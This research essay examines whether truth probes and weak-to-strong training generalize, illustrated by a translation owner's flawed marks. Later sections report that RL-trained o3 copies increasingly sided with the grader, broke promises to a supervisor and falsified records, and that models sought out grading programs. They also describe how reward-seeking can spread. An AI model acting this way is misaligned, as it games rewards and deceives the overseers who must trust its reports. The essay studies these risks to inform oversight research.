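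*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

A probe's score depends heavily on the choice of test examples. Suppose 50 of 100 statements are true, and Bob misjudges 10 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. A probe that always outputs Bob's answer still has an AUROC of 0.80 on all 100 statements. On the 20 where Alice and Bob disagree, Bob calls every true statement false and every false one true, so the same probe scores 0, while a probe that always outputs the correct answer scores 1.

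### Changing the speaker, the difficulty or both

In the first transfer, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts naming Alice and tested them on prompts naming Bob. On the Alice prompts, "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to answer" fit the labels equally well, much as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit easy questions. The two differ when the prompt names Bob.

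Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance, measured on examples like those it trained on. This rule needs no examples from Bob, but it may not suit other tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 of a Llama model, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked false negated statements above true ones.

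The second transfer was from Alice's easy examples to her hard ones. AUROC fell slightly, and it fell less for difference-in-means than for the other linear classifiers. The third, from Alice's easy examples to Bob's hard ones, combined the difficulty shift with the unreliable speaker.

Mallen and colleagues adapted performance gap recovered (PGR) to probes. The floor is a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is a probe trained to give correct answers on Alice's. These scores include examples where Alice and Bob agree, so the average floor is 0.53 instead of something near zero. The average ceiling is 0.89 for all examples and 0.87 for hard ones. The last two columns below convert PGR into the distance from the ceiling, in hundredths of AUROC:

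| Probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, easy Alice to hard Bob | Loss, Alice to Bob | Loss, easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | 4 | 8 |
| Difference-in-means, contrast pairs | 85% | 72% | 5 | 10 |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% | 7 | 11 |
| Difference-in-means | 76% | 69% | 9 | 11 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% | 10 | 14 |
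| CCS | 66% | 54% | 12 | 16 |
| CRC | 66% | 54% | 12 | 16 |

Adding the difficulty shift to the change of speaker reduced performance by a further 2 to 5 points. If training on easy examples causes about the same loss when Alice is the speaker throughout, the two losses are additive. That would fit the slight drop in the second transfer, but Mallen and colleagues show that drop only in a plot, so I can't say whether the interaction is positive or negative.

 

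The comparison is rough for two other reasons. The Alice-to-Bob test covers every difficulty, whereas a two-by-two design would test on hard examples in every cell. The ceiling also comes from the final layer, while most of the probes come from earlier layers, so a point or two of each loss may be unrelated to speaker or difficulty.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With the best method, adding the difficulty shift left PGR at 92% on sentiment and barely changed it on multiplication (90% to 88%), but cut it from 94% to 49% on subtraction. Across the nine tasks where the floor and ceiling are far enough apart for PGR to be meaningful, the extra loss from difficulty is almost uncorrelated with the loss from changing the speaker. Nine tasks is a small sample, but on subtraction, at least, transfer across speakers worked well only without the difficulty shift.

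The probes trained on Alice's easy examples fell short because they found a somewhat wrong direction, and most of the accuracy they missed could still be recovered from the model's activations. When Mallen and colleagues trained a final-layer probe on correct labels for Bob's own prompts, it scored about 0.862 on his hard examples, against 0.867 for Alice's. Training on more data didn't necessarily help. When CCS and CRC were trained on all the examples, including Bob's hard ones, their PGR dropped from 54% to 15% and 36%, respectively.

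### Recurrent models and extra names

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. They compared it with BTLM, a transformer of similar size. Difference-in-means probes transferred best from Alice's easy examples to Bob's hard ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM. The models' own answers averaged a little under 0.6 on Bob's hard examples and a little over 0.8 on Alice's, so these probes recovered about three quarters of the gap in Mamba and two thirds in BTLM. On some tasks, the probes failed completely. For example, Mamba's answers to Alice's hard squaring problems scored 0.77, but no probe got above 0.52 on Bob's.

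Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model had switched to Bob's rule. They used probe outputs on Alice's easy examples as a baseline and flagged outputs that were far from it. This separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but the detector might have been responding only to the change of name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested detectors on names not used in training. With Mistral 7B, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition. With Llama 3.1 8B, detectors averaged 0.89 or more on each arithmetic task but were near chance on sentiment and city populations, even though the model had learned both behaviors on those two tasks. Detecting a switch in behavior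 is a different task from reading the true answer, so the probe results may hold with other names, but relying on a single keyword clearly made detection easier.

### Wrong labels for the probe

The main transfer experiments trained probes on correct labels. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts, and these too failed to follow the model's output once the name changed to Alice. The owner's case falls between these two setups, because the marks on easy material are mostly correct but include a few regular errors, whereas Bob's answers replaced all the correct labels. None of these studies ran the matching test, which would train probes on Alice's easy examples with perhaps a tenth of the labels taken from Bob.

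Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, varied label quality when training whole models. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak label, produced by a small model, costs 10 cents, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The best mixture was all weak labels at $65, 90% weak labels at $257, and only correct labels at $4,097. Reserving the correct labels for questions on which the weakly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at $1,025. Those questions may have been harder than average, but the paper did not compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones.

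### How much Bob resembles a real competing concept

Bob may be an unusually easy test case. Mallen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural mechanisms, and that the model did not have to represent much other knowledge alongside Alice's and Bob's answers.

Later experiments suggest it matters how a model acquires a false view. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. On a scale where the model's typical false statement scores 0 and its typical true one scores 1, falsehoods the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. They compared this with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. In that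 case, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its false statements. Bob looks more like the historical figures. A probe might still read the truth if the owner's labels only teach her model to play her part, but it would be less reliable if the labels changed what the model represents as true.

Context can affect a probe more than Bob's name did, even when the model hasn't been trained to err. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts announcing "opposite day" in its training data so that it could not succeed by following the model's behavior. Then they replayed a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious. The probe still ranked general science answers correctly,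 but it ranked answers about the model's consciousness backwards.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that the training data for a probe can make a large difference. They placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play someone like a flat-earther. One earlier probe scored 0.33, worse than chance. Their own scored 0.98, after training that included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer.

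The difficulty shift was probably mild too. Larger numbers or more obscure cities don't necessarily add reasoning steps, and the quirky models' fine-tuning had supplied correct answers for Alice. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that required more counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. That experiment had no unreliable speaker like Bob, so the easy-to-hard failure did not depend on one.

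### Why the two losses need different explanations

In the quirky models, a probe is most likely to go wrong by tracking what the model is about to answer instead of what is true. On Bob's prompts, such a probe would reproduce Bob's errors. On Alice's hard prompts, it would do as well as a probe that tracked the model's knowledge of the truth, because the model has learned to answer those as correctly as it can. Tracking the model's answer can therefore explain why probe accuracy drops when the speaker changes, but not why it drops from easy to hard prompts when Alice speaks throughout. That drop must have another cause, such as a direction that fits small numbers better than large ones.

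This separation results partly from the design. Alice's easy examples include questions that Bob gets wrong, so their correct labels are evidence against his rule. The owner has no such labels for *actualmente*. A model would imitate her problem more closely if it always followed a flawed rule that gave wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. Then no name would mark the change from right to wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues describe this possibility and leave it to future work.

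Reading the right answer with a probe also doesn't change the model's output. Mallen and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction influences the model's answers by reflecting the activations to the opposite side of the probe's boundary. This changed the answers much more when the direction came from difference-in-means than when it came from logistic regression. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes were most reliable, perhaps because the altered activations disrupted later layers. The owner could use such a probe as a second opinion on a contract, but her model would still mark *actualmente* the way she does.

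## Tests with a feature more salient to the model than truth

Researchers can also look for true answers inside a model without labels. Like training on easy questions, this avoids the supervisor's mistakes on hard ones. But both approaches can pick up a feature other than truth, especially if that feature is more salient to the model.

CCS, one of the label-free methods that Mallen and colleagues tried on the quirky models, uses the fact that a claim can't be both true and false. For each contrast pair, it turns the activations from the "True" and "False" versions into two probabilities, *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training minimizes

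L = (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. The probe therefore learns to give confident, opposite scores to the two versions.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary other features do too. Suppose the import-firm owner's accountant comments on every translation. A probe that outputs *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when the accountant approves, and the reverse otherwise, has a loss of zero, however often the accountant is wrong. Any other yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains a comma, would also give a loss of zero.

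Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that label-free methods seem to discover whichever feature is most prominent, such as an opinion that the prompt attributes to a character. They expect later label-free methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know. The owner could be a character the model simulates.

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to prompting and to easy-to-hard generalization. They ran all the methods on the same data, which shows whether one distracting feature harms several of them.

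### A professor's opinion, punctuation and tense

The main test used math word problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a language model. The model under test was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in its pretrained form. It had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In each experiment, the researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it an extra feature:

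| Feature | What the researchers changed | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by over 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Because the choice was random, the feature carried no information about which solution was correct. A method that always picked the solution with the feature would be right half the time.

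Canavan and colleagues tested these existing methods, none of which uses correct labels for the word problems during training:

- *Zero-shot prompting* compares the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False".
- *Bootstrapped prompting* shows the model its own earlier guesses as if they were solved examples, asks again, and repeats this several times.
- *CCS and PCA probes* learn from the unlabeled problems. PCA finds the direction along which the "True" and "False" versions differ most.
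- *An easy-to-hard probe* learns from correct labels on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

The label-free probes still had a little help, because the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

To see what the drops mean, suppose a method is normally right 80% of the time but now follows the professor on some share of the problems. Its accuracy on those problems is 50%, which is 30 points lower. An overall drop of 10 points then means that it follows the professor on a third of the problems. A drop of 5 points means a sixth, and a drop of 2 points means a fifteenth.

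Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most salient of the three features. This explanation is circular without a separate measure of salience, such as the accuracy of a probe for each feature.

Apart from any difference in salience, the professor's opinion is normally evidence about the answer, while the other two features are not. Professors are usually right about arithmetic, so a model that is unsure of the answer has good reason to give the opinion some weight, whereas extra exclamation points are not evidence of anything. The model has no information that the professor in this dataset is right only half the time. Some of the drop could therefore be a reasonable use of misleading evidence, though it would be just as harmful to an owner whose accountant is often wrong.

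### Two features in the same text

In the second group of tests, the competing features were already in the texts, and the prompt told the model which feature to judge. The LIAR dataset contains political comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each comment has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Civil Comments contains reader comments from a news site, with labels for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

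| Dataset | What the prompt asked about | What the methods' answers followed | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning more than correctness | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity about as much or more | Bootstrapped prompting |

The methods did well when the prompt asked about toxicity, so a general inability to judge the comments does not explain the failures. The prompt's instruction had little influence on which feature most methods used.

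There are two possible explanations for this on LIAR. Political leaning may be more salient to the model than truth, as Canavan and colleagues propose. Or a small model may easily recognize a left-wing comment but not know whether its claims are correct, so politics is the only strong signal. Political leaning is less likely to be more salient than truth in a stronger model that knows the facts well, but a more capable model might also represent people's opinions better, so size alone doesn't determine which feature is more salient.

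The word problems make a better test of salience than LIAR because the researchers added the feature themselves. The problems are the same with and without the professor, so the model's knowledge of arithmetic can't explain the difference.

### Hybrid methods and ensembles

Canavan and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches. Label-free methods look for concepts that matter in the hard data but may find the wrong one, while training on easy labels targets the right concept but may not generalize to the hard data. Their hybrid probe minimizes a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard problems and the supervised loss on the easy ones. The easy labels should rule out concepts that don't fit them.

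A probe that follows the professor's opinion on the word problems can still pass this check. Suppose its score is the sum of two parts, one that tracks truth on number comparisons and one that tracks the professor's opinion. The number comparisons mention no professor, so the second part is constant there and the probe fits the easy labels. On the word problems, the second part can dominate and produce the confident, opposite scores that CCS rewards, so both losses are low. Ruling this out would require easy data that includes professors who are sometimes wrong.

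An *ensemble* combines many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 probes, either with random directions or from the first components that PCA finds. They weighted them in two ways:

- *Consensus weighting* adds probes one at a time. A probe that agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples gets a weight of 1, and any other gets −1, so that its answers count in reverse.
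- *Easy-to-hard weighting* gives more weight to probes that rank the easy statements well. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on them gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Ensembles did better on some of the tests. When the prompt on LIAR asked for factual correctness, only PCA ensembles gave answers that followed it more than politics. This makes sense if politics dominated the first PCA component and some later ones tracked correctness. But if many of the probes pick up a little of the same salient feature, their consensus will follow that feature rather than truth.

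No hybrid or ensemble worked reliably across the tests. Cluster-Norm didn't help with the professor, though other researchers had designed this way of normalizing activations for such distracting features. Rescaling the probes so that each had an equal spread of scores didn't help either, and it made the ensembles worse.

### What the tests imply for weak labels

Canavan and colleagues did not test any weak-to-strong method, or any method that fine-tunes the whole model. They say weak-to-strong methods are based on confidence losses similar to those of the label-free methods. That description fits OpenAI's 2023 confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, much as CCS rewards a probe for giving one of the two versions a probability near zero. Either loss can strengthen whatever feature the model already favors, even if that feature is the professor's opinion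 rather than the truth.

But plain weak-to-strong training has no confidence term, and weak labels contain information that the label-free methods lack. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 of the word problems, ignores the professor, and gets 70 right. A student that answers truthfully agrees with 70 of the labels, while one that follows the professor agrees with about 50, no better than chance. In the Bayesian terms used for the translator and the simulator, these labels favor truth over the professor by about 3,700 to 1. Even poor labels could therefore overcome a very salient feature, as long as the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to it.

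The advantage disappears if the supervisor also defers to the professor, and it reverses if the professor is the supervisor. OpenAI tested nearly this case in 2023 and found that putting the supervisor's opinion in the prompt eliminated almost all weak-to-strong generalization.

Similar sentences in a prompt thus damaged both kinds of generalization, which gives some support to a shared cause. However, the damage came about differently. Training rewarded OpenAI's students for following the opinion. The easy-to-hard probe had no such reward because its training statements never mentioned a professor, so the opinion interfered only when the probe was applied to the word problems. The studies also used different models, and OpenAI's training changed the model, while the probe only read a model's activations. Running both tests on one model, with the same opinions in the prompts, would show whether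 the two effects are similar in size.

In another of Canavan and colleagues' tests, the two approaches did not fail together. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Nearly all examples in real monitoring data are safe, so the researchers made 99% or 100% of the unlabeled training examples safe. No label-free method then scored an AUROC above 0.75 on the test sequences. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because its training data was separate and did not change. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

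The methods also gave confident scores to statements that have no correct answer. In a third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with statements of political values. A good method would give the political statements middling scores, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method gave them scores about as extreme as those for the math solutions, even when it ranked the math solutions well. This matters for methods that rely on such scores, including the selective training of Lang, Huang and Li, because a high score might mean only that some feature other than truth is salient.

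### A preference that only labels could convey

Truth can be salient enough for a label-free method to succeed. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a dataset by searching for the labels that best fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives a set of labels the score

U = α*P* − *I*

*P* is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others, so *P* is high when the labels seem to follow one concept. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. Without *I*, marking everything true would score well. The number α sets the balance between the two.

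The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the method picks an example, has the model label it given the existing labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck.

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the resulting labels were as useful as correct ones. TruthfulQA is especially relevant because it tests common misconceptions, where the popular answer is often false. If popular opinion had been the model's most coherent concept, the search should have settled on it. The method did moderately worse on TruthfulQA than training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. Truth may therefore become easier to find as models grow, at least when the prompt contains no one's opinion.

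The method also drew out an ability that people mostly lack. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test posts. The label-free method reached about 80%, the same as training with correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did much worse. Those labels were only 53.8% accurate on the training posts, so they contained little information about the task.

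To find a case where the method should fail, the researchers invented a personal preference for poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and prompted the Llama model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. Before running the test, the researchers had chosen a preference unrelated to how the model judges poems, so explaining the failure by that mismatch isn't circular.

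The model could detect the word "sun". With enough labeled pairs, it would probably also infer the rule, and then the labels would predict one another well. But nothing in the poems or the instructions singled out that rule from thousands of others. The owner's requirements may be similar. If she wants every letter to address suppliers formally, for example, the model can't discover this by making its labels coherent, so she has to tell it or give it examples.

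The labels that would teach the model her preference for formal letters would also teach it her misreading of *actualmente*. In both cases, her marks repeatedly disagree with the concept the model would otherwise use, and nothing in the marks distinguishes a preference to follow from a mistake to correct. A training method that strongly favors the concept the model already has would make the model less likely to learn both her mistakes and her legitimate preferences. This is mostly an advantage on questions of fact, but judging a translation involves both fact and preference.

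### How reinforcement learning changed whom a model followed

All of these tests used pretrained models, and later training may change which concept a model relies on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four copies of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

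Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model increasingly did what it expected its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, to reward. This is hard to see in ordinary behavior, because the actions the grader rewards are usually the ones the developers intend. They therefore gave copies of the model contrasting beliefs about what the grader would reward and what some other authority wanted.

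They did this by fine-tuning the copies on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code, while company leaders want double ones. The other set reversed the preferences. Each authority's preference appeared in about 4,600 documents, which described what the authority wanted but not how AI models behaved. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, partly because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test.

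The experiment also needed two opposing authorities because using only one left the cause of a behavior change unclear. In early trials with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required it, because it inferred that the leaders must want to comply with the law. A change in behavior after reading about the grader could likewise come from an inference about what users want.

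If *R* is the share of programs with a given feature, the measure is

Δ = logit *R*(grader wants it, other authority doesn't) − logit *R*(other authority wants it, grader doesn't)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first checked the measure on models that they had trained to please graders, users or company leaders. It identified the right authority on short programming tasks. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because it had leaned that way before the training.

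For o3, Højmark and colleagues compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law, using three features of coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the later copies sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. The gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later copies had simply become better at learning from documents, since that should have affected all the pairs.

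They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 times |
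| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 times |

When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy kept its promise 91% of the time, against the leaders' wishes, so it did not just have a stronger urge to finish. In a second task, which pressured the model to falsify records, the gap was again small for the early copy and large for the late one.

The trend was clear on short programming tasks and on the promise task, but weaker and less certain on a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of realistic programming exercises. It may also depend on the model and its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

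These measurements of behavior don't by themselves show that the concept of a grader became more salient inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite some separate evidence of that from another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, linear probes could distinguish training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that weren't. The distinction grew during training, as did the model's unverbalized reasoning about graders. Pushing the activations away from the grader concept changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, so the model was using the concept and not merely representing it.

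### How a habit can spread without a reward of its own

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, along with any habits that often accompany them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each answer either has a trait or doesn't, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's share = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

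Here *z* is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, *w* is the factor by which training strengthens an answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The trait spreads if answers that have it tend to receive more reinforcement, whatever the reason.

For example, suppose the owner's model reasons about how its answer will be scored in 20% of its attempts. If training strengthens those attempts by a factor of 1.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the share rises to 21.6% after one round and, if the advantage stays the same, to 63% after 20 rounds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same pattern in a toy simulation, where a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with good actions and rarer when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appears can't spread this way, because training has nothing to reinforce.

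In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They argue that such measurements would let researchers test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post based on a mathematical toy model, proposes a qualitative argument that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose, for example, that a model has 1,000 rounds of training. If all of them concern delivery notes, a habit that helps only with delivery notes is reinforced 1,000 times, as often as the general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of document, each specialized habit is reinforced ten times, while the general one can still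 be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds.

In the post's toy model, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. The boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability therefore requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

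This complicates one remedy for difficulty shift, which is to train on a wide range of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues' results support that remedy, because they found that models improve most on questions close in difficulty to their training data. If the owner's grader is reliable across the range, the variety does little harm. If the grader makes predictable mistakes on contracts, the variety could help the model learn legal Spanish but also strengthen its habit of working out which answers the grader will reward. The toy models don't show how large either effect would be, and variety in difficulty may matter less than variety in the type of task.

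### What the grader rewards and what a person would say

A model that follows its grader is not necessarily a human simulator. In reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics, the grader is often a set of automatic tests or an answer key. If the key is right, a model that tries to match it has to solve the problem, even if the human supervisor would get it wrong. Bronson Schoen, a researcher on the o3 study, writes that when models reason about a grader, they don't seem to have a human authority in mind at all. In programming environments, models sometimes search for an actual grading program.

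Suppose the owner stops marking translations herself and uses a program that checks them against a professional glossary. The glossary gives the right meaning of *actualmente*, so a model that follows the program translates the word correctly, while one that simulates the owner does not. But the program may give full marks to a sentence that has all the right terms but is missing a "not". The owner would notice that error in an email, so a model that predicts her opinion would keep the "not", which a model that predicts only the program's score might leave out.

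The two targets are the same when the owner's marks are the reward, or when the grader is a model trained to predict her marks. A model that follows the grader then reproduces her predictable mistakes, and weak-to-strong generalization suffers just as it would with a human simulator. Training on correctly marked emails would also not determine how the model expects a grader to judge contracts. It might expect the grader to apply the owner's standard, a professional's, or some automatic check. Its errors on contracts would depend on that expectation, so they may not resemble the owner's.

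This suggests a broader possible shared cause, which is that the model gives whatever answer it predicts will be rewarded. Comparing the student's errors with the supervisor's would detect this only if the model predicted that the supervisor's judgment would determine the reward. The o3 experiments do not show that such a model would give false answers to factual questions, because they measured choices about coding style and about keeping promises or falsifying records. A model can use the quotation marks a grader prefers and still report correctly what *actualmente* means.

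## What shared failure means for plans that rely on both

A shared cause of failure can help or hurt, depending on the plan. If the import-firm owner needs both kinds of generalization to work, she is slightly better off when they fail together, because two failures at once do no more harm than one. If she needs only one of them to work, she is worse off, because when one fails she can't fall back on the other.

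### Plans for tasks that people can't check

The best-known plan is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI gave a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to work out how to supervise more capable systems. AI assistants would help people evaluate answers that are hard to judge, an approach called *scalable oversight*. For tasks people can't supervise at all, the team hoped to control how models generalize from the supervision people can give. This part relies on both easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization, since the supervision comes from easier tasks and some of it is wrong. A footnote mentions that two other assumptions could break down, namely that models generalize well once people use them and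 that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training.

The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments were the team's first published result. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about how those experiments fitted the plan, Leike wrote that either approach could do the job alone if it worked perfectly, but expected to use both. He listed eight combinations, which differ in how much has to go right. Three of them would look like this in the owner's firm:

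| Combination | In the owner's firm | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the tasks | She marks what she can with an AI assistant's help, and weak-to-strong training covers the rest | Both, each on its own tasks |
| Split each task | She and the assistant break a contract into sentences, and a model trained on her marks judges each one | Both |
| Train with one, check with the other | Assisted marking trains the model, and a second model trained on her unassisted marks evaluates it | Either, since a bad translation gets through only if both miss it |

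Leike also roughly estimated how much each part might contribute. He measured capability in factors of ten of pretraining computation and aimed at models up to about four such factors beyond human level, a figure he called an educated guess. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one factor, and one or two more might be covered because judging work is easier than doing it. That would leave one or two for assisted oversight or other methods. The total depends on every part, so a cause that weakened two at once would leave a large gap.

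He didn't like relying on weak-to-strong training where nobody can check the result, which he called a "leap of faith on generalization". Very capable models would probably know when people were relying on generalization they couldn't check, so this would be a natural time for them to turn against their supervisors. He preferred to use the method to check models trained in other ways.

Ansh argues in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction and mix them freely. In one proposed hybrid, a person compares two answers with the help of the model's own critiques and says how confident they are, and the reward model trains only on the choices made with high confidence. In another, a person splits a task among copies of a weak model, and a strong model learns to imitate the team. Random noise in the labels is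 supposed to stop the strong model from merely simulating the team.

Adding noise to the owner's marks seems unlikely to keep the simulator from winning out over the translator for long. In the odds calculation, each of her regular errors favors the simulator by 19 to 1 when 5% of her marks are random. If she adds noise until 20% are random, each error still favors it by 4 to 1, so it takes five errors instead of three to outweigh a prior of 1,000 to 1 for the translator. Burns and colleagues also found that students trained with noisier weak labels copied less but were no more accurate.

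Anthropic's *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, gives easy-to-hard generalization a more explicit role. Anthropic's researchers suggest training only on easy tasks with reliable labels when the overseer's errors on hard tasks are likely to be systematic, because training on those errors would reward the model for imitating them. This makes easy-to-hard generalization a fallback for weak-to-strong generalization. They also ask about the tradeoff between good labels on unrepresentative tasks and poor labels on representative ones, which the owner faces in choosing between marking emails and marking contracts.

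In 2026, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, tested part of the superalignment plan by giving the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents, which did better than two human researchers. Wen and colleagues write that a general solution to the problem would make it possible to extend automated research to tasks where nobody can score the outcome. For now, the agents need a score to work toward, and calculating that score, performance gap recovered (PGR), requires correct answers.

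### How much correlation matters

Suppose each kind of generalization has a 20% chance of failing on contracts. If the failures are independent, a plan that needs both will fail 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and a plan that needs at least one will fail 4% of the time (0.2²). If the failures always coincide, both plans will fail 20% of the time.

For anything in between, let *p* be the chance that each fails and ρ the correlation between the failures. Then

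P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

P(at least one fails) = 2*p* − P(both fail)

With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, and the chance that at least one fails is 40% − 12% = 28%.

| Correlation | Plan that needs both fails | Plan for which either is enough fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the first plan's risk by less than a quarter but triples the second plan's. The effect on a backup is larger when the methods are more reliable. If each fails 1% of the time, the same correlation raises the chance that both fail from 0.01% to about 0.5%, a factor of 50.

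A shared cause can produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that one time in nine, the model answers with what the owner would say, and both kinds of generalization fail. The rest of the time, each has an independent 10% chance of failing. Overall, each still fails 20% of the time, and both still fail together 12% of the time.

The owner could improve her plan by halving the rate of independent failures from 10% to 5%, perhaps with more data or a better model, or by removing the shared cause. If either kind of generalization is enough, halving the independent failures lowers her risk only from 12% to 11.3%, while removing the shared cause lowers it to 1%. If the plan needs both kinds, the two improvements help about equally. Halving the independent failures lowers the risk from 28% to 19.8%, and removing the shared cause lowers it to 19%.

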